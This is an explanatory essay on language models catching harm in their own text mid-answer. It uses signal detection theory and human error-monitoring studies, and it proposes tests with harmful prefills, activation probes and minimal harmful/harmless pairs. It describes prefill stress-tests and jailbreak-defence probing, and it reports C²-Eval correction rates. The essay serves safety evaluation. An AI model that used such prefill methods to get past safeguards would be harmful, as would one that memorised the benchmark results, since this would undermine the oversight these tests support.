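# Language models monitoring their own text for harm: salience, thresholds and false alarms

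## Noticing harm in one's own text as a detection problem

A language model can begin an answer well and then write something harmful partway through. Sometimes it then breaks off, writes that it has made a mistake and changes course without being asked to check its text. This behavior, called mid-generation self-correction, is useful because it can happen before the user has the whole harmful answer, but it is unreliable. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to people listening for faint tones, provides a way to describe and measure that unreliability.

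In an invented example, a user with back pain has a box of 1 g paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets and asks a chatbot how to take them. In one version, the answer starts sensibly, then states that there is no daily limit and that the user can keep taking tablets until the pain stops. The chatbot then writes "Wait, that's wrong" and gives the right instructions. In the other version, it advises one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours, then moves on to hot-water bottles and ends without a correction. These figures are correct for 500 mg tablets. For 1 g tablets, the UK NHS guidance *Paracetamol for adults* allows only one at a time and no more than four in 24 hours, so the second answer permits twice the maximum dose.

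Both versions could lead to an overdose, which can damage the liver, and the second may be more dangerous because the user has no reason to doubt it. The two passages are therefore close in severity (the damage they could do) but differ in salience (how strongly a harmful passage stands out from harmless text).

### Tokens, activations and supplied beginnings

Language models write in tokens, which are mostly short words or fragments of words. At each step, the model passes the user's question and any answer written so far through a stack of layers, then produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. Each layer also computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations hold the information the model has computed about the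 text, possibly including the fact that a dose is too high, and a small trained classifier called a probe can sometimes detect such a property from them.

A model can correct itself because it processes its own words as input once it has written them, so evidence against a phrase can arrive after the phrase. But an ordinary model cannot delete what it has written. The word "eight" stays in the text, and the model can only correct it by adding more.

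A language model continues from whatever text is already in its answer, so a tester can write the first words, known as a prefill. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presents this as a way to control format. Prefills are also useful for research on self-correction. A well-trained model rarely gives bad dosing advice on its own, but a tester can place the same bad advice at the start of a thousand answers and count the corrections. This is possible with models whose weights can be downloaded, but Claude 4.6 and later models don't allow it, according to a changelog from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

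Identical words have identical effects on a model's computation, whoever wrote them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) checked this by feeding the exact tokens a model had generated back in as fixed text, and the probe gave the same readings. But a tester's words are rarely the ones the model would have chosen. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when a few continuations hold nearly all the probability. Entropy was three to four times lower when chat models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere.

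Models can sometimes report the difference too. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences and then asked whether the text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertions in 9–35% of cases, depending on the method of insertion, and never disowned text it had written. It also often drifted back to its usual answer without flagging anything. The preferences were deliberately trivial, such as independent over blockbuster games. If the inserted text had been harmful, it would have been unclear whether a model turned away from it because of the harm or because the wording was not its own. For the same reason, correction rates measured with harmful openings supplied to the model may overestimate how often it corrects its own slips.

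### Evidence, threshold and act

Three stages separate the wrong dose from the word "Wait". The model needs evidence, meaning some difference in its activations between harmful and harmless text. That evidence must pass a threshold. The model must then correct the text by breaking off and writing something better. The uncorrected paracetamol answer could have failed at any of these stages. Perhaps nothing in the activations connected "eight" with the 1 g tablets in the question, or the connection was too weak to make the next token a correction instead of a fluent continuation. A model could also break off at the right moment but replace "eight" with "six", which is still too many.

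In an ordinary chat model, the threshold is implicit in how probable "Wait" is relative to the many tokens that would continue the sentence. Nobody sets it as a number, but training or instructions can presumably shift it.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign that a model can have evidence of harm in its own text without correcting it. Zhao and colleagues had seen models complete a plainly harmful answer and then add a warning. To find out whether the signal was there earlier, they appended "Note that this is" to unfinished answers and computed how likely the model was to continue with "illegal and unethical". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any extra training, this continuation tended to be more likely for harmful answers than for harmless ones, yet the model had gone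 on writing the harmful answers. The two groups overlapped considerably at the end of the answer and much less at the strongest point during the writing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pull of fluent continuation suppresses the model's awareness of harm, but that goes further than the measurement. The appended phrase itself invites a judgement, so the result shows that the evidence is available when the phrase prompts for it, but doesn't quite show that it competes with the next word while the model writes.

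*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) tests for harm more directly. Its method shows a model its own partial answer and compares the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" as the next word. The text counts as harmful when the first probability exceeds the second, which sets an explicit threshold at half of their combined probability. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe detects harm in the first tokens of an answer from one direction in the activations, while a different direction pushes the model to refuse. This hints that the model uses different mechanisms to represent evidence of harm and to act on it.

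The gap is even wider for anomalies unrelated to harm. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", while the model was writing. The swap made the following tokens less predictable to all 19 models, but the share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%. The size of the drop in predictability did not indicate how often a model would remark on the word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest drop but flagged the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, which flagged it most often, had a drop a third as large. The drop itself is weak evidence of monitoring, since garbled text is harder to continue whether or not anything is monitoring it.

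A model can notice a problem in its text and still fail to correct it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) began a model's answers with off-topic text. The model broke off and started again in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When the researchers instead pushed the model's activations towards an irrelevant topic throughout the answer, it restarted in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. These tests used off-topic rather than harmful text, but anyone who counts corrections of harm will also need to measure how often the model tries and how often the attempt works.

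In self-monitoring, as the term is used here, the model that is writing supplies all three stages, the evidence, the threshold and the act, without being asked. This is narrower than several related designs. A common safeguard is a second model that reads the output and blocks what it judges harmful, so the second model handles all three stages. In other designs the evidence comes from the writing model but added software does the rest. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracks risk from the model's activations during writing and edits those activations when the risk is high, and the finished system of Zhao and colleagues stops the answer by a rule outside the model. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a single model but asks it to review its draft for breaches of higher-priority instructions and then rewrite it. When asked, the model recognised its own non-compliant responses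 with near-perfect accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to a separate filter, however.

### Two distributions and four outcomes

Green and Swets's *Signal detection theory and psychophysics* (1966) sets out that arithmetic for the human senses. Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) is a practical guide to the formulas and lists uses beyond the senses, such as lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. In each case an observer has some amount of evidence and answers "yes" if it exceeds a threshold.

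For a model's own text, the amount in question is the evidence of harm. Harmless passages do not all produce the same amount. A correct answer about opioid doses will look more alarming than one about hot-water bottles. Harmful passages vary as well, and some of them, like the eight tablets, look quite ordinary. Plotted as two bell curves, the harmless passages lie further to the left and the harmful ones further to the right, with an overlap in the middle. A threshold is a vertical line through the picture. The model corrects everything to the right of the line and leaves everything to the left, which gives four outcomes:

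| | Model corrects | Model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Text is harmful | Hit | Miss |
| Text is harmless | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of harmful passages that the model corrects, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless passages that it corrects. The other two rates are 1 − H and 1 − F, so H and F together contain all the information a yes-or-no test can give. Moving the line to the left raises both H and F, and moving it to the right lowers them. The model can get more hits and fewer false alarms at once only if the curves overlap less.

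Signal detection theory assumes one amount of evidence per passage, but a model's evidence changes with every token. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, note the same limitation for people, since the theory is static and ignores how evidence builds up over time. A tester therefore has to decide first whether to score the whole answer, where a correction at any point counts, or a single moment in the answer. Rates from the two methods are not comparable.

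Two measures summarise the picture. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold, in the same units. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0, and about 84% lies below a point one standard deviation higher, so z(84%) is about 1.

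Suppose a model corrects 80% of harmful passages and 5% of harmless ones. From tables or a spreadsheet, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Only 5% of the harmless curve lies above the threshold, so the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above that curve's centre. The centre of the harmful curve is another 0.84 above the threshold, because 80% of that curve lies above it. The distance between the centres, d', is therefore 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49 (calculated from unrounded values). The midpoint between the centres is at 1.24 and the threshold is at 1.64, so c is about 0.40. A positive c means that the model leans towards leaving text alone, and a negative c that it leans towards correcting. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.

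With d' fixed at 2.49, moving the threshold changes both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. With the threshold at the midpoint, the model would correct 89% of harmful passages and 11% of harmless ones. With the threshold one standard deviation higher, it would correct 60% and 1.2%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold, and each point on it is called an operating point. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful passage carries more evidence of harm than a randomly chosen harmless one. This area is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation and about 0.96 for a d' of 2.49.

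Researchers have begun to apply these measures to language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to the general question of when a model acts, and counts acting when it should as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies them to an overseer model that checks another system's recommendations, to distinguish an overseer that can no longer tell flawed work from sound work (lower d') from one that has become readier to reject everything (lower c). Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, analysed refusals by 13 models. Their results concern users' requests, not harm in the models' own text, but they show that the two quantities can change separately. The average criterion rose from 0.30 under system prompts that stressed refusing to 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, while the effects on d' were smaller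 and less consistent.

### One accuracy figure, several monitors

A single percentage can hide the most important fact about a model's self-correction, even though it is the most natural way to report it. This applies both to the share of harmful answers that the model corrected and to the share of all test answers that it handled properly. The four monitors below are invented, and the test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

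| Monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Same evidence, high threshold | 22% | 0.06% | 61% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Weak evidence, middling threshold | 61% | 39% | 61% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| No evidence | 22% | 22% | 50% | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The second monitor has evidence as good as the first one's, but it misses nearly four in five harmful answers because it acts only when the evidence is overwhelming. The third can barely detect harm, yet it has exactly the same accuracy. Judged by hit rate alone, the second monitor looks no better than the last one, which corrects answers at random. But lowering the second monitor's threshold, perhaps just by changing an instruction, would make it perform like the first, with some added false alarms. Changing the threshold of a monitor without evidence would only make it correct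 more or fewer answers, harmful and harmless alike.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers in the test. If nine in ten are harmless, a model that never corrects anything scores 90%. A claim about self-correction therefore requires both a hit rate from harmful text and a false alarm rate from comparable harmless text. Researchers cannot calculate d' or c from a study that tests only harmful answers.

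### When the two curves differ in spread

The formulas assume that both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, which makes d' independent of where the threshold lies. If this assumption is wrong, moving the threshold also changes d', which can be mistaken for a change in sensitivity.

Harmful text ranges from blatant to barely detectable, so its evidence may well spread more widely than that of harmless text. Suppose the harmful curve is twice as wide as the harmless one and its centre is two harmless standard deviations higher. The formula then gives a d' of 1.5 when the threshold is one harmless standard deviation above the harmless centre, 2.0 when it is two above, and 2.5 when it is three above. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so a developer who had only made the model more hesitant to flag text would report a large gain in detection.

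Detecting unequal widths requires several pairs of hit and false alarm rates, which can come from several thresholds or from graded ratings of how harmful each passage seems. If the z-scores of the hit rates, plotted against those of the false alarm rates, fall on a straight line with a slope of 1, the widths are equal. The slope is the harmless standard deviation divided by the harmful one, so the invented case would show a slope of 0.5. When the widths differ, the area under the ROC curve is the safer summary because it does not require equal widths.

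Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem, because they make z infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of corrections and 1 to the number of passages, for both harmful and harmless text, before computing the rates. Self-correction studies will often need this fix, because many models almost never correct harmless text. In McKenzie and colleagues' control runs, which had no interference, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart.

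Comparing that zero with the 7–13.5% of off-topic beginnings that the model abandoned gives a rough illustration with real numbers. The comparison is imperfect because the control answers had no supplied beginning and the subject is relevance, not harm. With the half-case adjustment to the control count, d' is between 2.4 and 2.7 and c is about 2.5 or a little more. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the model distinguishes off-topic text well but has a high threshold for abandoning it. But if the off-topic curve is twice as wide as the on-topic one, the same rates put the two centres only 0.9 to 1.6 on-topic standard deviations apart. At the low end of that range, the area under the ROC curve falls from about 0.95 to 0.65, not far above chance. The published rates fit either account, and choosing between them would take more operating points from the same model.

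## What research on human error monitoring predicts

An experimenter can easily get several operating points from one person by paying them first to report an error only when they are sure, then to report one at the slightest doubt. Psychologists have done this with people catching their own mistakes, and have recorded brain activity as a separate measure of the evidence. This research deals with wrong key presses, slips of the tongue and overlooked details rather than harm, so its numbers don't apply to language models. But its explanations lead to predictions about models, and a tester could check most of these predictions with a probe and a set of harmful and harmless passages.

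### Paying people to move the threshold

*Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring* (Steinhauser and Yeung, 2010) reports an experiment in which sixteen people saw two boxes of black and white pixels for 160 ms and pressed a key to indicate which was brighter. Half a second after each answer, the word "error?" appeared, and participants pressed the space bar if they thought they had answered wrongly. About a third of their answers were wrong. In one condition, participants lost 10 points for missing an error and 2 for a false alarm. In the other, the penalties were reversed.

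Electrodes on the scalp pick up two responses to mistakes. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head within about 100 ms of a wrong key press. The error positivity (Pe) is a rise in voltage further back, roughly 200 to 500 ms after the press.

Steinhauser and Yeung asked whether either response reflects the evidence for an error or the decision that one has occurred. Raising the threshold makes people report fewer errors, so a response that reflects the decision should shrink when averaged over all errors. A response that reflects the evidence should have the same average over all errors, but a larger average over reported errors, because errors with weak evidence are no longer reported.

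| | Misses cost more | False alarms cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 82.1% | 43.3% |
| False alarm rate | 21.0% | 4.6% |
| d' | 1.82 | 1.66 |
| c | −0.07 | 1.02 |
| Pe, all errors (microvolts) | 0.97 | 2.46 |
| Pe, reported errors only (microvolts) | 1.43 | 4.64 |

The payoffs moved the criterion by about one standard deviation and left sensitivity nearly unchanged. The Pe for reported errors more than tripled, as expected if it measures evidence, while the ERN did not respond to the payoffs. The Pe over all errors also rose, though it should have stayed level if the payoffs changed only the threshold. The rise for reported errors was reliably larger, but the payoffs may also have changed the evidence a little.

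Steinhauser and Yeung also trained a classifier to tell errors from correct answers using the brain recordings. The training labels didn't show which errors the participants had noticed, yet the classifier's output predicted whether they had noticed an error better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.62.

The design transfers to a language model almost unchanged, with a probe in place of the classifier. A tester would train the probe to separate harmful from harmless passages, then run the model under two system prompts, one that makes it more likely to correct itself and one that makes it less likely. If the prompts move only the threshold, the average probe reading over all harmful passages should be the same under both, but the average over corrected passages should be lower under the first prompt. Under either prompt, passages the model corrects should have higher readings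 than those it leaves alone. Since a prompt also changes the activations directly, the tester would need readings from harmless passages under both prompts as a baseline.

### Errors made in haste

Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, then kept the payoffs equal and tried to change the evidence instead. Eighteen people did the same brightness task, once under pressure to answer about 50 ms faster than their practice average and once with 50 ms more than that average. Earlier simulations had predicted that people would notice fewer of their errors when they had more time.

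In those simulations, the brain gathers evidence for both answers until the evidence for one reaches a limit and triggers the key press. The brain keeps processing the picture after the press. If the answer was hasty and wrong, the evidence for the other key soon overtakes it, and this reversal is the sign of an error. A slower wrong answer requires more evidence before the press, so the evidence for the right answer takes longer to overtake it and the reversal is weaker.

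The results matched the prediction. Without the pressure, people made fewer errors (21.5% versus 33.1%) but reported a smaller share of them (76.6% versus 81.7%), though the difference in reporting fell just short of statistical significance. The Pe fell from 1.81 to 1.25 microvolts across all errors, and by the same amount across reported errors. Steinhauser and Yeung conclude that the evidence was weaker without the pressure.

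The signal detection measures alone would have led to a different conclusion, that the threshold had risen. Sensitivity barely changed, from 3.23 to 3.15, while c rose significantly, from 0.56 to 0.73. But c measures the threshold relative to the evidence curves for errors and correct answers, so it rises even when the threshold stays where it is if both curves shift down by the same amount. The estimates are also fragile, since the false alarm rates amount to only about three false alarms per person in each condition. In a model too, a change in c doesn't show that the threshold has moved unless a separate measurement, such as a probe's, shows that the evidence did not change.

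The finding about haste also suggests which harmful words a model should catch most easily. If the model gave a harmful word a probability of only 5% before the software picked it, the word resembles a hasty error, because the model's computation favored something else. If models are like people in this respect, they should correct such words more often than equally severe words to which they gave a probability of 90%. A tester can check this by recording the probability of each word as the model writes it and comparing the correction rates.

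This is a second reason to distrust high correction rates in tests where the tester writes the harmful opening of the model's text. Such an opening consists mostly of words to which the model would have assigned low probability, and those may be the easiest to catch.

### Evidence that builds up over time

In *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021) explicitly treat noticing one's own error as a signal detection problem, with the error as the signal. In their account, evidence of an error builds up after the choice, and the person reports the error if the evidence reaches a boundary and misses it otherwise. They take the payoff experiment as a sign that people can raise or lower the boundary strategically. Other researchers prefer a second-order account, in which a separate monitor reads the evidence behind the first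 decision.

The review also describes how error detection unfolds over time, which the model of two curves and a line leaves out. In one experiment it covers, people pressed a button as soon as they realised they had made an error. The Pe rose faster when they realised sooner, but it reached about the same height just before the button press whether they were quick or slow. This pattern would occur if people became aware of an error when the signal reached a fixed boundary.

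To test whether a model accumulates evidence to a boundary before correcting itself, a tester would align probe readings from different corrections at the token where each correction begins, such as "Wait". If it does, the readings should climb over several tokens before that point, more steeply for early corrections than for late ones, and end at a similar level. If they stay flat and then jump, a single decisive word probably triggered the correction.

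Zhao and colleagues found that the signal of harm was clearer partway through the answers than at the end. This is some evidence against simple accumulation in models, since accumulated evidence should be clearest at the end. Their prompted measure may not reflect what drives spontaneous corrections, but a tester who reads the evidence only at the end of an answer could miss a signal that has already faded.

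### Noticing an error without knowing the right answer

Most explanations of the ERN involve a clash between the answer a person gave and the correct one, so they require the brain to represent the correct answer in some way. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, tested whether people can notice an error without an ERN. Participants pressed a key to classify a letter that had three identical letters on each side. The surrounding letters always belonged to a different key from the target, so pressing their key was always wrong. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the target. Participants who pressed the surrounding letters' key on these trials could know they had made a mistake, but not which key would have been right.

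The main analysis covers only the 21 of 33 participants who reported more than 40% of these errors. They reported 81.6% of them, about the same share as when the target was visible (84.0%). When they had pressed one of the other keys, and so could only have guessed, they called the answer an error 2.9% of the time and said they were unsure 93% of the time. The errors they reported were followed by a clear error positivity (Pe) but no detectable error-related negativity (ERN).

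The absence of the ERN is less certain than the title implies. The ERN was absent when errors were compared with correct answers to briefly visible targets. But when errors were compared with correct answers to targets that stayed visible longer, there was a small but significant negativity, which Dumsky and colleagues attribute to a difference between the two sets of correct answers. The test of whether the two brain responses behaved differently across conditions also fell just short of significance. Still, the participants who used the rule clearly caught errors they could not have corrected.

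A language model might likewise stop because its text breaks a rule, even if it has no correct text to put in its place. A tester could compare two sets of harmful passages. In the first, the model can give the correct content when asked separately, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol. In the second, it can tell only that the text is forbidden, for instance because its instructions rule out any dosing advice for infants. If models resemble Dumsky and colleagues' participants, they should break off about equally often in both sets but replace the text with correct facts only in the first.

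People with aphasia (language impairment after brain damage) also reject words without replacing them. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020) cites a study in which these rejections were more common for errors of meaning (38%) than errors of sound (8%). A score that counts only successful repairs would miss this kind of detection.

### Two accounts of how speakers catch slips

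A language model's task is closer to speaking than to pressing keys. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, report that speakers revise about one utterance in ten. In a classic collection of slips, speakers corrected 70–80% of sound errors and 50–63% of wrong words, but these hit rates come without false alarm rates.

Willem Levelt proposed that speakers monitor their own speech with the system they use to understand other people's. This system processes both what they say aloud and their inner speech before they say it. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (Roelofs, 2020) defends a computer model of this idea, which compares the word selected for speaking with the word the comprehension system recognises. The account assumes few extra mechanisms, because people need a comprehension system anyway and already use it to notice other people's mistakes.

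The best experimental evidence that people monitor their inner speech by listening to it comes from a task in which they silently checked the names of pictures for a particular sound. Their speed depended on how far the sound was from the point where the name becomes distinct from every other word. That point also affects how quickly listeners recognise a spoken word, but it did not affect how quickly the same people named the pictures aloud. Gauvin and Hartsuiker object that the participants monitored silently, and that the effect may come from how predictable each sound is rather than from listening.

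In the rival account, by Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, speakers can catch an error before they say it, without listening for it. In their computer model, seeing a cat activates the word "cat" and, more weakly, related words such as "dog". After a fixed number of steps, the model selects the most active word and measures conflict, which is high when the two most active words have similar activation. It then does the same for the sounds. If the conflict exceeds a criterion, the monitor treats the selected word as an error. This works because conflict is usually low for correct words and high for errors.

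The best argument for this account comes from people with aphasia. Nozari (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, found that how well they detected their own errors was strongly related to how well they could produce words and not significantly related to how well they understood them. Roelofs replies that self-monitoring depends on a direct link from the production system to the comprehension system. Damage to that link could explain why some patients understand other people well but miss their own errors, though this reply also makes the listening account harder to refute.

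The dispute is partly about labels. Nozari argues that Roelofs's model is no longer comprehension-based in Levelt's sense, which involves deliberate attention. Roelofs replies in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that an account is comprehension-based if it uses the comprehension system, whether or not the process is deliberate. Nozari also doubts that any single mechanism could do all the monitoring that conversation requires.

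According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, the conflict model's published criterion catches about half of errors and raises a false alarm on fewer than 1% of correct words. A hit rate of 50% with a false alarm rate of 1% gives a d' of 2.3 and a c of about 1.2, so the simulated monitor has good evidence and a high threshold. With the threshold at the midpoint, it would catch about 88% of errors but also flag 12% of correct words. Gauvin and Hartsuiker give 16,000 words as a typical day's output, for which the midpoint threshold would produce nearly 2,000 false alarms, compared with at most 160 at the higher threshold. So a speaker who misses half of their slips may just have a sensible threshold.

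In a language model, a tester can measure both kinds of evidence, conflict and listening, for the same word. A small gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, just before the software picks one, corresponds roughly to conflict. The activations when the model then processes the word as input correspond to listening. The measure that better predicts when the model corrects harmful text is the stronger candidate for the evidence the model uses.

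The conflict measure has an obvious weakness in free text. A picture of a cat has one right name, but an answer about tablets could continue with "take" or "use", and similar probabilities for these two words do not indicate an error. The measure might detect that a model gives "four" and "eight" tablets similar probabilities, yet be useless for detecting bad advice to which the model assigns high probability. Cetoli's word-swapping results are also mildly discouraging, but they compare different models, not passages within one model.

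People detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own. A language model processes a user's message and its own answer with the same network, so a harmful passage should produce similar evidence in either. If the model flags more passages in user messages, both harmful and harmless, the cause is probably a lower threshold there rather than stronger evidence.

After detecting an error, whether by finding a conflict or hearing the slip, a speaker still has to find the right word. In *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, Burgess and Nozari propose what they describe as the first computational account of how people repair speech errors, and argue that a simple automatic mechanism can produce most repairs. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a related idea, that the correct word is often still highly active just after the slip. If the same holds for language models,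 their repairs should be better when the right word was a close runner-up at the moment of the error. For example, if a model wrote "eight" when the right word was "four", the recorded probabilities would show whether "four" was its second choice.

### Slips into taboo words

Embarrassing speech errors can help test whether people guard against some errors more than others. In the spoonerism task, participants silently read several word pairs whose first letters follow one order, then say aloud a pair with the letters in the opposite order. Some swap the initial sounds. The experimenter chooses the final pair so that a swap would produce either a taboo word or an ordinary one. In the version by Motley, Camden and Baars, described by Roelofs, people made fewer swaps when the result would have been taboo, but their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose more.

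Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, ran the task in German with 32 students, who each spoke 152 word pairs of each kind. The students swapped the sounds in 0.91% of the neutral pairs and 0.43% of the taboo pairs. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one slip per person (1.38 against 0.65). The researchers also cite an earlier experiment that found more taboo slips than neutral ones, so even the direction of the effect is not settled.

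If the effect is real, people may have better evidence about taboo slips, they may need less evidence before they stop one, or taboo slips may arise less often to begin with. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it counted only spoken slips, not those people caught silently, and did not measure false alarms, such as needless pauses before a correct pair.

A lower threshold for taboo slips would also cause more false alarms, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one pair in ten provokes a silent slip in both conditions. People would then be catching about 91% of the neutral slips and 96% of the taboo ones. A threshold 0.4 standard deviations lower for taboo pairs would explain the difference without any gain in sensitivity. If people hesitated needlessly over 1% of correct neutral pairs, they would do so over about 2.6% of correct taboo pairs, or four pairs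 per person instead of one or two. If they caught more taboo slips because they had better evidence, needless hesitation would not increase in this way.

According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, skin conductance was higher on taboo trials even when people made no spoken slip, which suggests that the taboo word had registered somewhere. But skin conductance doesn't show whether a person on a given trial caught a silent slip or had the correct plan all along and was only on guard.

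For language models, the corresponding question is whether severity lowers the threshold for correction. A model might correct fatal dosing advice more often than advice that would cause a stomach ache, even when both are equally salient. If a lower threshold explains the difference, the model should also correct harmless text more often when the subject is dangerous, such as an accurate answer about opioid doses. A test should therefore pair each severe passage with a harmless one on the same subject, a comparison the taboo experiments lacked.

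### Familiar errors and rare ones

People also miss errors they know enough to detect. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From words to meaning*, asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The illusion depends on the two names being close in meaning. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water. Hardly anyone misses the error when the question names Nixon instead.

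A language model that can state the correct fact when asked may therefore still leave a wrong version in its own answer. Misses should be most common when the harmful detail closely resembles the harmless one, as in the paracetamol example, where eight tablets would be correct for weaker tablets. Researchers could test this by keeping severity constant and varying only the resemblance. For example, they could replace a safe medicine with either of two equally dangerous ones, one from the same family and one from an unrelated family. They would also need to ask the model separately about both substitutions, to confirm that it knows they are dangerous.

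People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If sensitivity was unchanged, the threshold had risen by almost one standard deviation. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded from further experiments that rarity shifts the threshold without changing sensitivity. Several attempts to prevent the shift failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback worked.

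Harm is rare in a well-trained model's answers, so we might expect the same effect there, but it would have to arise differently. A human searcher learns that targets are scarce from the last few hundred images. An ordinary chat model's weights do not change as it answers, so it can learn how rare harm is only from its training or from text in the current conversation.

A tester could easily check the second route with two conversations, each containing twenty earlier answers. Ten answers in one conversation would include a corrected harmful error, compared with only one in the other. The tester would then measure hits and false alarms on the same new passages in both. If rarity affects models as it affects people, both rates should be higher after the ten corrections, and d' should stay the same. The ten examples would also show the model what a correction looks like, so the other conversation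 should also include nine corrections of harmless errors, such as arithmetic mistakes.

### Where the comparison fails

On the listening account, when a speaker sees a cat but says "dog", the monitor compares the spoken word with the intended one, "cat". A language model may have nothing to compare its words with. Nozari points out that a comparison requires two separate representations, one of the target and one of the outcome. If the right answer were available in the same form as the response, it would be puzzling that the system had not produced it. Nozari uses this argument against some theories of human speech, but it applies at least as strongly to a model whose only output is the next token.

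The conflict account avoids the difficulty, because how closely two words compete can be measured without knowing which is right. The rule-based errors in Dumsky and colleagues' experiment also avoid it. A model can recognise that a passage is dangerous without having intended to write a safe one, and this may be the more common case for harm.

Evidence that a model intended to write something would have to come from its activations. For the paracetamol answer, a tester could train a probe to read the number of tablets before the model writes it, then force the model to write either that number or a different one. If the model intended the number the probe read, the probe should still read it after the forced word, and the model should correct itself mainly when the forced number differs from it, even if the forced number is safe and the intended one was not. A model that corrects only dangerous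 numbers, regardless of the earlier reading, is checking for danger rather than for departures from a plan.

The other difference is when an error can be stopped. Speakers sometimes cut a word off within 150 ms of starting it, whereas hearing the error, recognising it and stopping would take 350 to 400 ms, so they must have begun to react before they heard themselves. Taboo slips that speakers suppress before saying anything would be a still earlier case. In a language model, anything that works against a harmful word before the software picks it only makes the word less probable, and counting corrections misses harm that the model never wrote. Once the word is in the text, the model can't remove it. If the model has written an instruction to take eight tablets, that instruction remains in its input when it writes "Wait", along with any fluent sentences it has since built on it.

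## Measuring how often a model corrects itself

Most of the predictions above call for the same material: harmful and harmless passages, and a count of the corrections a model makes to each. Anyone who can supply the start of a model's answer can collect these counts without reading its activations. The test has five steps:

1. Write pairs of passages, one harmful and one harmless, that differ as little as possible.
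2. Place each passage at the start of the model's answer to an innocent question, and let the model continue several times.
3. Ask raters or a judge model to label each continuation as a correction, a silent change of direction or neither, without telling them which passages are harmful.
4. Work out the hit rate from the harmful passages and the false alarm rate from the harmless ones.
5. Compute d' and c from the two rates.

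None of the studies below takes all five steps, and most of them leave out the harmless passages.

### C²-Eval, a benchmark from 2024

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested ten models that are now old. Their benchmark, C²-Eval, consists of 500 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from an existing dataset. They began the model's reply with the first 10 to 80 tokens of each answer, then sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens. GPT-4o judged whether each continuation turned away from the harmful answer.

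| Model | Corrected after 10 harmful tokens | Average over 10 to 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Phi-3 Small 7B | 95.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| ChatGLM4 9B | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 31.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.0% | 15.1% |
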